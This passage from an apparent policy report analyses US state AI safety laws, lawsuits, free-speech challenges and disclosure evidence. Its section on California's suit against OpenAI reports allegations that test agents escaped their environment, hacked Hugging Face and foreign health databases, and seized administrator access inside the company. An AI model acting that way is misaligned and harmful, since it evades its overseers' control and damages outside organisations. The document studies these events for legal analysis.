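An AI company that advertises a biology filter after switching it off could face the same kind of case. But deception law has gaps. Courts often dismiss vague praise, such as a claim that safeguards are "robust", as sales talk. A single missed test may not make a company's description of its usual practice deceptive. A company can also avoid most of the risk by publishing nothing.

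SB 53 fills some of these gaps. A large developer must publish a safety framework, and the state doesn't have to show that a broken commitment misled anyone.

But older laws can carry much larger penalties. California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, allows up to $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations could match SB 53's maximum. A court can find a very large number of violations in one marketing campaign. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation.

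### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into OpenAI after its agents hacked Hugging Face during the company's own tests. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) covered the investigation in early September, relaying reporting by Politico. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His department was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry complied with California law.

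On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it, in San Francisco Superior Court. He mainly accuses OpenAI of running dangerous experiments carelessly and misleading the public about them.

The California Attorney General alleges that, in its experiments, OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in an environment they could escape. Hundreds of agents then attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. In the preceding weeks, the state says, OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. The state also describes similar attacks discovered later, including some on foreign government databases that held health information. In another attack, the agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

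The deception claim concerns OpenAI's public assurances that it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and secure test environments. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. He appears to use the alleged policy breaches mainly as evidence that the assurances were misleading. If so, OpenAI could be liable even if it never published those policies.

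Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its business practices and pay civil penalties. Boone adds that Bonta wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the hack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework to identify when agents act against the company's instructions or goals.

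His point about the industry has some support. The evaluator METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or restrain them with written instructions (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). That could help OpenAI argue that its testing was no more careless than anyone else's. It is a weaker answer to the charge of deception, because a company that promises constant oversight has to provide it whatever its rivals do.

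The caption of Bonta's complaint cites two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The opening allegations and the accounts by Lecher, Boone and Johnson don't mention SB 53 either. It could still matter to the case, since a violation of another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

Bonta does not appear to have explained the choice publicly, but the differences between the laws suggest several reasons.

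| Law | What the state must prove | Does a reasonable, good-faith mistake excuse the company? | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, duty to follow the framework | The developer did not do what its published framework requires | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| SB 53, ban on misleading statements | The developer made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework | Yes | Up to $1 million per violation |
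| Unfair Competition Law | The practice was unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public | No general exception | An injunction, repayment and up to $2,500 per violation |
| Public nuisance | The company helped cause a substantial and unreasonable interference with the public's safety or rights | No general exception | Removal of the danger |

Remedies are probably the most important reason for using the older laws instead of SB 53. Bonta wants OpenAI to change how it tests models, and SB 53's penalty section allows only monetary penalties. The older laws also don't require a link to a catastrophic risk. State officials had already said that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, so a case under that law could have become an argument about whether the danger was large enough.

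The Unfair Competition Law also lets the state sue over conduct that a company never promised to avoid. Bonta can argue that the testing itself was unfair and ask a court to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, much as a court would have done under SB 1047's duty of reasonable care. But "unfair" is a vague standard, and a company may not learn what it requires until a court rules.

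Bonta had another possible basis for a claim. When he cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks. A promise made directly to the state is harder for a company to rewrite than its own framework. The caption does not mention this agreement.

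As of early December, the lawsuit was less than three weeks old and its claims were still allegations. The lawsuit concerns experiments inside the company, not jailbreaks of a public model. But the same laws could apply to a developer that advertised strong safeguards against biological misuse while knowing that an expert could break them in 10 minutes.

### Suits by nonprofits and other states

Some private groups can also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) used it to sue OpenAI, arguing that the Hugging Face hack violated the state's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST seeks injunctions, including one against unauthorised access to other people's computers, but not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without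 merit".

LASST has to show that it was itself injured. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the hack. That argument could succeed, because the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as an injury in 2023, in the California Medical Association's case against the insurer Aetna.

If LASST's approach works, a watchdog such as the Midas Project could try a similar suit based on SB 53 violations. It could argue that a developer's violation of its own framework is an unlawful business practice, cite the staff time it spent responding, and ask for an injunction. SB 53 reserves its civil penalties for the Attorney General but does not expressly address this kind of suit. A developer would reply that the Legislature meant to leave all enforcement to the state, and a court might agree.

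Other states can sue without a framework law of their own. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The Florida Attorney General alleges that they put speed and profit ahead of users' safety while falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. The claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, and the state wants up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that in September Florida also asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

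### Whether penalties teach companies to promise less

A developer violates its framework when its conduct falls short of what it promised. It can avoid a violation by improving its conduct or by promising less, and promising less is usually cheaper.

Suppose Quillon plans to have each outside team test its models for 60 hours, whatever its framework says. It releases four models a year, and each has a 5% chance that a team falls short because of illness or bad planning. If Quillon promises 60 hours, it can expect a violation about once every five years. If it promises only 10 hours, it will almost never commit one, even though it does the same testing, and the law does not reward it for promising more.

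Some company behavior fits this prediction, such as the many qualifiers in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI's promise not to deploy a model with unacceptable risk does not, but European rules probably influenced that promise, so it's hard to know what the state laws alone would have produced.

SB 53's penalties are unlikely to explain much of the caution at the largest companies. For the $30 billion company, one maximum penalty every five years averages $200,000 a year, which it earns in less than four minutes. If $1 million is too little to make such a company keep its promises, it is also unlikely to deter it from making them. Injunctions, embarrassing records and large consumer-law penalties more plausibly explain the caution, and companies faced all of those before SB 53.

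Deception law and SB 53's ban on misleading statements can still apply to a promise that a company moves into a voluntary policy, so the move protects the company less than it might expect. To avoid both, the company would have to stop making the claim in public, and it could then lose customers who want to know how it protects its models.

Better drafting can preserve some ambition in a company's commitments. Quillon could promise at least 20 hours of testing by each team and state separately that it aims for 60. It would violate its framework only if a team did fewer than 20 hours, and readers could still compare its results with its target. Officials could also encourage ambitious commitments by seeking small penalties for minor failures that a company reports and fixes quickly, since the law already ties the amount to severity.

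The laws also limit how little a company can promise, because a developer can be penalised for leaving a required topic out of its published document. But neither state could penalise a developer for choosing a 10-hour test over a 60-hour one if it described the shorter test in just as much detail.

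## Free-speech and federal challenges to the laws

A developer can also ask a federal court to strike down SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Both laws work mainly by requiring companies to publish information, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. Separately, the White House has been trying since December 2025 to restrict state AI laws.

### Why a duty to publish is a free-speech question

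Suppose a state requires every new car to stop within 40 metres. A carmaker may object to the cost, but the state has not told it to say anything. If the state instead requires the carmaker to publish an essay on how dangerous its cars are, the company can object that the state is forcing it to speak.

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that US courts treat a law that makes a company publish information about its products as a regulation of its speech. A duty to publish a framework and summaries of risk is a law of this kind, whereas a rule that a model's safeguards must hold for five hours regulates how the product performs. Whether a publication requirement survives a First Amendment challenge depends heavily on which of three tests a court applies.

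| Test | When courts apply it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone says | A compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it; few laws pass |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from the *Central Hudson* case | Commercial speech, such as advertising | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
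| *Zauderer* review, named after another case | Some compulsory commercial disclosures | Purely factual and uncontroversial information, reasonably related to a substantial interest, without an undue burden; most laws pass |

Courts used to apply *Zauderer*, the test easiest for the government to meet, to most factual disclosures by businesses. Its use became less predictable in 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required crisis pregnancy centres to give out certain information. *Zauderer* covers only uncontroversial information, and the court found that abortion was anything but an uncontroversial topic.

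Lower courts have since found even technical subjects controversial. They have struck down required cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical that forms in fried food, and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. In 2019, however, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a local rule requiring shops to warn customers about radiation from phones carried in a pocket.

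Two other Ninth Circuit decisions involved laws more like SB 53. In 2024, the court blocked a law that made social media companies report on how they handled topics such as hate speech and misinformation, though it suggested that a state could make them disclose their existing policies. It also blocked a law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children and the steps they took to reduce those risks.

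Like the reports required by the children's law, a frontier AI framework describes risks and steps to reduce them. The children's law raised a concern about censorship because it required companies to judge which content was harmful, but that concern is weaker for content such as instructions for making a nerve agent.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The first big test of these doctrines on an AI law concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that filtering training data is probably the best safeguard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and that outsiders can't check the filtering without disclosure. The summaries must cover whether and why a developer cleaned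 its data, but they are so general that a reader might not learn whether it removed any virology papers.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and made three claims:

- The law unconstitutionally compels speech, and courts should apply strict scrutiny to it.
- Its training data is a trade secret, so forced disclosure takes its property without compensation.
- The law is too vague for a company to know how much it must disclose.

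xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have paused AB 2013 during the case. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. He thought the summaries it requires were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI models. He applied intermediate scrutiny rather than *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has mostly used *Zauderer* for misleading advertising. He found it too early to tell whether AB 2013 required more disclosure than necessary, and added that xAI might have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" as the case developed.

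xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard its arguments on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, the court had not published a decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused his own proceedings until it does, and AB 2013 remains in force. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals. S.T.O.P. (2026), an anti-surveillance group that supports the law, answers that xAI has already complied without apparent harm to its business.

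The appeal decides only whether xAI gets temporary relief, but the court's reasoning could affect other laws. A broad free-speech ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich of LASST, the nonprofit suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, told Transformer that he expects the courts to favour California, though LASST filed a brief on California's side. He also worries that repeated requests for injunctions could switch laws on and off unpredictably, even if the states usually won.

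xAI's other two claims pose less of a threat to the framework laws. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, as Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. AB 2013 also covers models released as far back as January 2022, before companies knew they would have to disclose anything about them, which helps xAI's property claim. The vagueness claim depends on the wording of AB 2013. Quillon could make a similar complaint about SB 53, which doesn't define a "material modification" to a framework, but it would have to win that argument separately.

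### Which parts of SB 53 are most exposed

A ruling on climate disclosure may be a better guide to SB 53 than the dispute over training data, because the ruling concerned reports about risk. On 9 November 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a divided Ninth Circuit panel considered two California laws that require large companies to publish climate information, and reached different conclusions about three kinds of disclosure.

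California's SB 253 requires companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy, which are facts about their operations. The Ninth Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny and found that this requirement would probably survive. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the court's comparison of these figures to "product warnings in capital markets". The judges also credited studies in which mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%.

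The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to California's requirement that companies disclose emissions from their suppliers and customers. The requirement probably fails that test because it concerns other people's conduct. The requirement to report climate-related financial risk probably fails it too. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that these reports require companies to predict an uncertain future and make value-laden judgements on a politically contested subject, within a structure set by the state.

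Here are two sentences that Quillon might have to publish under SB 53:

> Two outside teams each attacked the model for 60 hours and found no universal jailbreak.

> Quillon considers it unlikely that the model will contribute to a biological attack that kills more than 50 people.

The first is a report of something that happened, like an emissions figure. The second is a prediction of what strangers might do with the model, and it uses the state's definition of a catastrophe. A challenger would focus on sentences like the second.

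No court appears to have applied the climate ruling to SB 53, so the ratings below are inferences from these cases.

| Duty under SB 53 | Closest comparison | Exposure to a free-speech challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a model | A company's own emissions | Low |
| Summarise the results of safeguard tests | A company's own emissions | Fairly low |
| Publish a framework | Social media companies' existing policies | Moderate, because the state chooses the topics |
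| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk | Climate-risk reports; reports on risks to children | High |
| Follow the framework | An ordinary rule about conduct | Low, but the duty needs a framework to follow |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Consumer protection law | Low |

California would have good arguments even for the duty most open to challenge. Quillon would be describing its own product, whereas the climate law made companies predict legislation and damage to their reputations. SB 53 also leaves Quillon free to set its own thresholds and to conclude that the danger is tiny. Preventing mass deaths is also about as compelling an interest as a state can have.

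The state's argument is weaker on the link to commerce. AB 2013's disclosures can help a customer choose between chatbots, but someone who wants help with a spreadsheet is unlikely to choose a chatbot for its resistance to bioweapon jailbreaks. The people most at risk from a jailbreak may never have bought the product. California could reply that investors and business customers care about a developer's safety record, as investors do about emissions.

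Under intermediate scrutiny, California would also need evidence that publishing frameworks directly advances public safety, and it has nothing as clear-cut as the 7% to 8% figure. A general suspicion that companies exaggerate wouldn't be enough either. In the climate case, the court rejected the state's argument about preventing misleading speech because the record didn't show that companies routinely misled people.

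The climate ruling is preliminary. The losing side could ask a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and the district court still has to decide whether the valid parts of the emissions law can stand without the rest. SB 53 could face the same question. If a court struck down the requirement to publish risk summaries, large developers could still have to publish frameworks and follow them, but if it struck down the requirement to publish frameworks, the duty to follow them would have nothing to apply to.

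### Federal attempts to block state AI laws

President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states and asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways to override state rules.

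The order specifically told the Commerce Department to identify laws that might violate the First Amendment by compelling AI developers to disclose information. The federal government could therefore use much the same argument against SB 53 as xAI is using against AB 2013.

An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. A federal agency can sometimes displace state law, but only with power that Congress has given it, and Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reported in late October that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which has opposed each federal attempt to override state AI laws since the order, argues more broadly that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In practice, the order pressures states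 mostly through lawsuits and the threat to funding.

As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a federal suit against SB 53. There is probably none against the RAISE Act either, although one could still come when the act takes effect. Addicting Info calls Colorado the test case in the dispute between Washington and the states. The White House's own task force also weakened one possible argument against SB 53 when it said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately.

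Congress could override the state laws by passing its own. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That would probably suspend much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, though the states could argue that rules on released models regulate use rather than development.

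In return, the draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and the leading labs would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Neither California nor New York requires audits. But House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Congress does not appear to have passed it or any similar law by December. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and supporters will then have to reintroduce any unfinished bills.

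### How a state performance standard would fare

A performance standard would probably withstand a free-speech challenge better than a framework law. One reason the climate-risk law failed was that California could have regulated emissions directly instead of making companies talk about them. By the same reasoning, a state that wants safeguards to hold for five hours can require that directly. The industry fought SB 1047 as the heavier burden, but the bill's duty of reasonable care was less exposed to a free-speech challenge than SB 53's risk summaries are.

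A performance standard would still require someone to report the test result, but that result would be a number of hours, which is a fact like an emissions figure. A clear test would also make the law harder to challenge as vague.

Developers could challenge a performance standard on different free-speech grounds, claiming that the answers a model must withhold to meet it are protected speech. The executive order also targets laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs", and a correct recipe for a nerve agent would be a truthful output. A state could respond that it has a compelling reason to block such recipes and that its rule covers little else. That argument would be much weaker if the standard also covered, for example, political misinformation.

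The Justice Department could instead argue that the standard burdens trade between states, another ground the order suggests. Developers prefer to release one model nationwide, so a five-hour rule in California could in effect become a national rule. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though farms in other states raised nearly all the pigs. A safeguard standard that treated Californian and outside companies alike would have a good chance of surviving too.

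Congress could preempt either a transparency law or a performance standard. Developers would have more reason to lobby for preemption of a performance standard, because it could keep a model off the market.

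## Evidence on whether publicity and self-set commitments improve safeguards

If a developer challenges SB 53 on free-speech grounds, California may have to show that publishing safety frameworks makes people safer. Publishing a framework can make a model harder to jailbreak only if someone reacts in a way that pushes the developer to improve its safeguards. Customers, investors, the developer's staff, rival developers and regulators could all do this.

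But outsiders can hardly observe how well a model resists jailbreaks, and most of the people a biological weapon would hurt are not the developer's customers. Studies of disclosure laws in other fields suggest how much these two problems matter.

### Customers

Customers can put pressure on a developer only if they can tell a strong safeguard from a weak one and would switch products over the difference. Restaurant hygiene meets both conditions. In January 1998, Los Angeles County started giving restaurants a grade card after each hygiene inspection, and most of its cities soon required restaurants to display the card in the window.

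Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched three years of the county's inspection records with tax data on the revenue of 13,544 restaurants. Before the cards, a restaurant's hygiene score made no difference to its revenue. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than they would have with a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5%.

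Inspectors might have marked more generously once a bad grade could cost a restaurant money. Jin and Leslie therefore checked hospital admissions for food-borne illness and found that the grade cards had reduced them by 20%.

That figure became popular with policymakers. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) identified debates about adopting restaurant grades and found that officials or commentators cited the figure in 61% of them. But it was probably wrong. Ho and colleagues reproduced it from the original five years of hospital data, then added data from 1983 to 2009. The longer record showed that a large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California, and that admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994, well before the county introduced grades. When they applied the original method to other southern Californian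 counties, which had not changed their grading, they found almost the same "effect" there.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their finding of a decline relative to California as a whole, but acknowledged that it was not statistically significant relative to the rest of southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rules might have improved hygiene nearby. The outbreak is the better explanation, because a rule introduced in 1998 can't have caused a decline that began four years earlier.

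Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. The revenue result still suggests that customers respond to a clear grade, but without the hospital result it is much less certain that kitchens became cleaner.

Restaurant grades also have advantages that AI safety documents lack. A diner who ignores a bad grade is the one who gets ill. Government inspectors decide the grade, and Los Angeles needed about 75,000 inspections in 2003 to run its system, according to the Transparency Policy Project. Customers also see the grade as they choose where to eat, whereas few people read a system card before they open a chatbot. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that showing hygiene scores on the review site reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, and that a special warning reduced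 it by a further 9%.

Even a clear grade for jailbreak resistance might not affect sales much. Stronger safeguards can make a model refuse harmless requests more often, as SecureBio found with GPT-6 Astra. Customers notice these refusals, while the safeguards mostly benefit other people, so some customers might even prefer the model with the worse grade.

Leslie cautioned that grades would not work everywhere (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). He worried that health insurers might chase the best grade even if the grading criteria were poor. Similarly, a developer could train its model to resist the exact attacks in a published test.

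Customers don't always react, even when they are the victims. In 2014, the retailer Home Depot disclosed that hackers had stolen 56 million of its customers' card numbers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, studied 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks. They compared stores that had a branch of the company's main competitor within three miles with stores that did not, because angry customers could switch more easily if a competitor was close. They found no evidence that customers switched. Their sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to about 16%, but their estimate for visits makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely.

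Telling people about a data breach may still help them protect themselves. By the end of 2009, 45 US states required companies to notify people whose personal data they had lost. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission to compare identity theft across states as they adopted these laws. It found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. Breaches caused at most 35% of known identity thefts, so the reduction in all known identity theft was only about 2%.

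Romanosky and colleagues describe two ways the laws could have worked. Companies may invest in security to avoid the expense and embarrassment of notifying people, and people who receive a notice can cancel their cards or freeze their credit. Only the first has a real equivalent for jailbreaks. If a developer announces that its biology filter has failed, members of the public can do very little to protect themselves.

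The researchers measured identity theft rather than reported breaches because companies report more breaches once the law requires it, so a successful law can appear to make the problem worse. Officials in California and New York will have the same difficulty if they judge the AI laws by the number of incident reports.

### Investors

Investors can influence a company's safeguards even if the harm falls on other people, but they need to believe that weak safeguards will cost the company money and to have a measure of those safeguards that they trust.

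Evidence from mine safety is encouraging. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety citations and injuries in their reports. The same records were already on a government website, so any effect had to come from putting them where investors would see them.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners don't report to the SEC. Safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%, while productivity fell by 0.9%, according to *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from Chicago Booth, the business school where most of the researchers worked. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* explains that the researchers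 counted citations per hour of inspection, so a change in the number of inspections would not by itself distort the comparison.

Investors did seem to notice when a company disclosed a safety citation in an SEC filing as well as on the government website. The typical share price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse than when the citation appeared only on the website. If the citation was for an imminent danger, mutual funds also reduced their holdings more than twice as much.

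These results show that publicity can reduce harm to people who are neither customers nor investors, in this case miners. But the investors received a record of actual injuries and of failures that government inspectors had cited, and mine owners could not decide for themselves what counted as a citation.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act give investors nothing comparable. Each developer describes its safeguards in its own way, and neither law requires these descriptions to appear in its financial reports. The comparison with mines would be much closer if every developer had to give its shareholders an independent tester's estimate of the cost of jailbreaking its latest model.

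### Staff, managers and the effect of planning

A framework could also improve safeguards even if no outsider reads it. An engineer who wants another week of testing can point to a promise that the company is legally required to keep. Managers who have to explain how they test their filters may discover that nobody has tested one of them. This works only if the promises are specific and the company lets its staff raise problems. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed feared that the company had discouraged its staff from raising them.

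The closest precedent for a framework law comes from pollution control. In the 1990s, 14 US states made factories plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. Massachusetts, for example, required written plans instead of limiting emissions. Researchers call this management-based regulation because legislators require companies to manage a risk but let them choose the goal and the method.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied just over 31,000 factories in states with and without planning laws. The factories that had to plan reduced their toxic releases more and were more likely to change their processes to produce less pollution in the first place. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, report that factories covered by planning laws cut their releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable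 factories.

Coglianese and Nash explain that planning can uncover changes that both reduce pollution and save money. A company may not look for these savings until the law makes it, but it has good reason to act once it finds them. Planning for AI safety may sometimes work the same way, since a developer that reviews its filters might find a serious gap that costs little to fix.

However, many improvements to safeguards have commercial drawbacks. Running more classifiers uses more computing power, longer testing delays a release, and stricter filters annoy legitimate users. A manager who has finished the plan may therefore still have good commercial reasons to do nothing more. Coglianese and Nash warn that without enough incentive, companies may "simply go through the motions".

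The pollution figures also come from the factories themselves. EPA's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (2004), a progress report on the research project that produced Bennear's paper, estimates that reporting thresholds may explain up to 40% of the recorded decline in Massachusetts. If a factory just above the threshold for a chemical cuts its use by 2% and drops below it, the factory no longer has to report, and all of its pollution disappears from the total. An AI company that trains its next model with 9 × 10^25 operations could similarly fall outside the framework laws, however easy the model is to jailbreak.

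*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of pollution prevention plans, argues that better monitoring could also lead companies to report more or less pollution, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports.

Other management-based schemes have had mixed results. Coglianese and Nash describe a survey of 3,200 manufacturing facilities. Those that had adopted environmental management systems because their customers insisted reported lower energy use and fewer spills, but in other areas they did no better than facilities without such systems. More than 300 metal-finishing companies joined a voluntary federal programme and reduced their pollution, but many of the improvements had happened before the programme began.

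The big improvement in biological safeguards that the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 came before SB 53 took effect. Developers were already capable of such gains without the law, so similar gains after it took effect would not by themselves show that it worked.

The EPA report does offer an argument for framework laws. According to its model, planning rules are likely to be more cost-effective than conventional ones when companies differ greatly, when the risk is uncertain or hard to measure, and when a regulator would need a lot of information to write detailed requirements. AI misuse meets all three conditions. But if a risk is hard to measure, it is also hard to tell whether the plans have reduced it.

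### Rivals and regulators

Developers can learn from each other's published frameworks, and a company with weak safeguards may be embarrassed into catching up. This would improve jailbreak resistance only if developers revealed enough to help their competitors without helping attackers, and if they wanted to match the best competitor.

Competitors with weak safeguards can also lower standards. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies change their frameworks, notes that since 2025 OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has let the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. Anthropic's voluntary policy also depends partly on what competitors do.

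Regulators could use what companies publish to write better laws. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see this as the main purpose of SB 53. They argue that legislators risk locking in ineffective rules if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious danger if they wait. A law that generates evidence could help them avoid both.

To learn about jailbreaks, however, regulators need comparable test results and reports of serious failures, and SB 53 guarantees neither. California's officials did learn about a gap in the law from the Hugging Face hack, but they knew about the hack because the companies disclosed it voluntarily.

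The table compares the four kinds of law from other fields with a framework law.

| Law | What companies had to do | Where the measure came from | Main result | Resemblance to a framework law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | Display a grade | Government inspectors | Revenue responded to grades; the fall in illness did not hold up | Weak, because the government judges the result |
| Data-breach notification | Tell people that it had lost their data | Victims' complaints | 6.1% less identity theft from breaches | Weak; closer to incident reporting |
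| Mine-safety disclosure | Put citations and injuries in financial reports | Government inspectors and mine operators | Citations down 11%, injuries down 13% | Partial; closer to publishing test results |
| Pollution-prevention planning | Write their own plans to reduce toxic chemicals | Factories' own reports | Larger falls in reported releases | Strong, because companies set their own goals |

Even pollution planning differs from a framework law in how results are measured. Bennear could compare thousands of factories because a pound of a chemical is the same in every one, whereas each AI developer can choose its own jailbreak tests and decide what counts as a failure.

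### Whether AI companies kept earlier promises

In 2023 and 2024, before SB 53 became law, 16 AI companies publicly made eight voluntary safety commitments to the White House, including having people attack their models before release. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had kept them.

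The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, so it doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly, and a company could have excellent defences against theft by employees and sensibly keep them secret. A high score also doesn't show that a model resists attacks well, because none of the 30 questions covered that. A company could earn credit for inviting outsiders to attack its models even if those attacks succeeded within minutes.

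The six highest-scoring companies all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. They may have influenced each other, or just had more staff to do the work and write about it. Wang and colleagues also could not tell what companies would have done without the commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, would probably have tested their models for jailbreaks anyway.

The researchers recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them. SB 53 corrects part of the problem by requiring publication, but it still lets companies write promises too vague to check.

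Transparency indices add little evidence about SB 53's effect. According to Zhu, the Foundation Model Transparency Index found that developers became more transparent at first and then less so, but its 2025 edition came out before the law took effect. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index came out afterwards, and its grades for frameworks still varied widely among the companies the law covers. After five months, the law had therefore not brought every framework up to the same standard, although it might have improved some of them.

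### How frameworks have changed since SB 53

Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of seven companies' frameworks. A change counted as material if it altered something important, such as which models a commitment covered or whether the company "will" do something or only "may". For 230 (75%) of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, the company weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section.

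Zhu also compared revisions before and after 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. The share of these changes that loosened a commitment fell slightly, from 78% to 72%. These are the six revisions after that date:

| Company | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft | 9 | 4 | 8 |
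| Naver | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Google DeepMind and Meta strengthened more existing commitments than they weakened, while the other four companies did the opposite. The overall result is more favorable if new commitments count as improvements. Together, the six companies added 121 commitments and weakened 117, though Meta made nearly half of the additions. The count of additions for Naver, a South Korean company, is probably too high because only a summary of its earlier framework is available in English.

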